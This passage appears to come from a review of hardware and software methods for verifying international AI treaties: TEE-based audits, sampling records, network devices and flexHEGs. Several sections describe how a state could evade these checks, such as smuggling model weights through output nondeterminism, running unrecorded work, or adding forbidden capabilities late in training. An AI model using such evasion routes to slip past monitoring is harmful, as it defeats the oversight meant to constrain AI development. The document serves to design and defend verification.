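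The scheme can only enforce rules that software can apply to digital records. It also works poorly for AI systems that use the internet as they run, because outside tools give them a way to move data in and out.

A third country or an international institution would run the neutral data center. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if it feared a raid. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Both schemes depend on this facility and would fail if it could not be secured.

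But the scheme strictly needs confidential computing only in the neutral data center. The two sides could concentrate their best protection on that one small site, which might have no network connection, rather than on every data center the Prover owns.

### Two prototypes of the private test

Researchers have already built small versions of the testing step. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design. First, a model's owner can compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. Next, the owner and an auditor each load encrypted material into a TEE, which runs the auditor's tests and publishes a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Finally, a member of the public using the model can get proof that it is the one that produced that result.

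They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that at the time ran only on ordinary processors. They gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies. For comparison they ran the same model outside the TEE and, uncompressed, on a GPU. Speed and cost are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces:

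| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE barely affected speed or accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy came from compressing the model and limiting how much text it could handle, and most of the lost speed came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices give about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of the processor without a TEE. Neither figure is a good guide to current hardware, because Asad and Grunseid found that a confidential GPU can run a model almost as fast as an ordinary one.

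The prototype also requires both sides to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs and accept the result from whichever they trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but puts the secrets at greater risk, because an attacker could steal them by breaking any one of the TEEs.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. The test used prompts that no model had ever seen, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. It was meant to keep the prompts hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators. A second test used secret prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the British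 AI safety institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

Hidden code was a problem here too, because Google's program for running the model contains trade secrets. The plan was to let the owner black out parts of the code while software confirmed that those parts called only approved functions, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this requirement proved too much work, so the evaluators accepted that some of the code would go unchecked.

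A rival state probably would not have accepted this evaluation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud it was on, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Under a treaty, the Prover would then control the evidence about itself. The evaluators also read the model's answers, so they learned much more than whether it passed. Trask and colleagues published no scores, and their figure of less than 5 percent for computing overhead comes from NVIDIA, not their own measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which suggests that states would need a lot of time to agree on each test.

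Both prototypes check a model that its owner chose to submit. They don't show how the owner trained that model or whether the owner has others it did not submit. To check either of these, the Verifier needs commitments from the machines that did the training.

### Opening a sample of the records

A large training run would produce far more records than the neutral data center could test, so the Verifier would have to pick some at random. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance of catching a violation. If a share *p* of the records is false and the Verifier opens *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

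1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The same formula works for records of forbidden work. Suppose the Prover's machines divide their record of a run into segments, 1 percent of which break a rule, and the Verifier opens 300. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the Verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. This is true whether the run has a million segments or a hundred million, so bigger runs do not need bigger samples.

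Rare violations are much harder to catch. If only one segment in 10,000 breaks the rule, opening 300 segments gives a 3 percent chance of finding one, and the Verifier would have to open about 30,000 to get back to 95 percent. A serious violation can be this rare because changing a finished model takes little computation. A Prover could train a model legally for months and then add a forbidden skill in a short final stage, so the Verifier would want to check such stages separately and more thoroughly.

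The illustration assumes that the machines recorded every segment and that the tests detect any violation in the segments the Verifier opens. If the Prover can run work without recording it, that work is never in the sample, however many segments the Verifier opens, so the source of the commitments matters more than the size of the sample.

### Commitments from existing chips

In the first scheme, confidential computing on the Prover's own AI chips produces the commitments. Both sides agree on a program that hashes each job's inputs, outputs and code, and attestation confirms that the machines loaded that program.

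The Verifier has to trust the keys and designs of NVIDIA and of Intel or AMD, and the inspections and cameras used to guard the machines. The scheme covers NVIDIA's chips from Hopper onward and other makers' chips that support confidential computing, but not older chips. Harack and colleagues think it could spread quickly because companies are already buying chips with the features it needs.

Ansari lists three things such hardware might prove: that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, that a training run did not use a banned dataset, and that a run stayed under a limit on total computation. The safety test can fit on a single protected machine, but the other two proofs require complete records from every protected group of chips in the run.

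Software for recognizing the work is also missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to confirm what a workload's code does, and where its model and data are, when the Prover may have disguised them.

### Commitments from the network

The second scheme adds a new hardware device to the network and does not change the AI chips. Whenever data passes through, the device saves a full copy for the Prover and sends the Verifier a commitment to it. The chips need no special features, so the scheme also works with older ones.

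Chips working closely together exchange too much data to record in full, so Harack and colleagues would place the devices around groups of dozens or hundreds of chips, or around the whole data center. Inspectors would have to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data across that boundary, which is getting harder as transmitters shrink.

The Verifier no longer has to trust NVIDIA, but both sides have to trust the network device. Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or three independently designed devices that compute the same commitments, so that any mismatch raises an alarm.

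Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that avoids the need for any processor both sides trust. (Cankaya works at the Oxford hardware lab that three of the report's co-authors founded.) It would sit between the data center and the outside world and do three things:

- It overwrites the parts of each message's address label where the Prover could hide information. The replacement values are random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the outcome.
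- It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the Prover can't signal through their timing.
- It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.

Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light in two, let each side watch what the other's components send. The Prover can confirm that only hashes go to the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover has not changed them.

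The largest remaining leak is the AI's own output. Running a model twice can give slightly different text, so a checker who repeats the computation must allow for small differences, and the Prover can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would shrink this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

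A device at the data center's boundary also misses work that stays inside. The Prover could train a forbidden model there and might have trouble getting it out, but could still use it inside to answer a few important questions, which would require sending out very little data. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend additional devices on the internal network.

They have not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites address labels at that higher speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

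### Building the checks into new hardware

A chip designed for verification would have the checking mechanism right beside the computation. Most owners would lack the skill to tamper with the mechanism, and it could block forbidden work. Harack and colleagues see these advantages but are wary of adding new on-chip mechanisms, for three reasons.

First, nobody could inspect the finished chip without destroying it, as is true of chips already on sale. Second, letting the two sides watch the chip being designed and made would expose trade secrets that firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and their governments, guard closely. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, found that no single way of checking design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary. Third, manufacturers would need several years to produce the new chips and replace enough of the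 old ones.

Off-chip devices avoid much of this. They can do one narrow job with simpler, older kinds of chip, which inspectors can examine or the two sides can make together. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and deploy them in as little as several months. That seems realistic for a prototype but optimistic for use in a treaty. The Oxford report leaves open how long deployment at scale would take, and about a year after it appeared, the most detailed design had still not been built.

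In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues argued for a more ambitious device, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. As Harack and colleagues describe it, a secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and apply the agreed rules. Nobody would have to trust the AI chip, so the enclosure could also hold older chips. The device could prevent a violation, whereas a commitment exposes one afterwards. A strong enough enclosure might make cameras and inspectors unnecessary, but Harack and colleagues consider this speculative because the enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a state that owns it.

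*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a gradual route in which companies and governments would first install the devices for other reasons, such as securing their own data centers. If governments later agreed on a treaty, for example to ban training runs above a certain size without international approval, much of the equipment would already be in place. The weakness is that no international body would have watched those early devices being made.

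If the devices recorded nearly all the significant work in a data center, its owner could show that no forbidden run had taken place there. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that this would prove nothing about data centers without the devices.

### How soon it could work

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, would not rely on any one of these methods. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

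- security features in AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that compare a data center's power use, for example, with the work it declares
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, while external devices are the best way to make existing chips verifiable. They place flexHEGs in the second layer and note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip, so fitting them to old machines may be harder than it sounds. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that a state could get around all three technical layers until much more research is done.

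This broadly agrees with the Oxford report, although the two are not fully independent because Miles Brundage is an author of both. Baker and colleagues also have an easier task, since they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while Harack and colleagues want a system that could extend to small data centers.

The Oxford report rates rules on data-center computations as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The five years start when governments commit to the work, so the longer they wait, the later the rules become verifiable. The rating is easier to believe for training than for everyday use of AI. A few conversations with a model might be enough to help someone design a weapon, so the Verifier would have to examine a large share of all use, and most methods of checking a model's answers take many times longer than producing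 them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that overseeing all use of a model may require new chips or secure enclosures around existing ones.

If states needed an agreement sooner, they would have to rely mainly on simpler methods. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the closest to ready because they need no new technology. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state whose staff are loyal or afraid.
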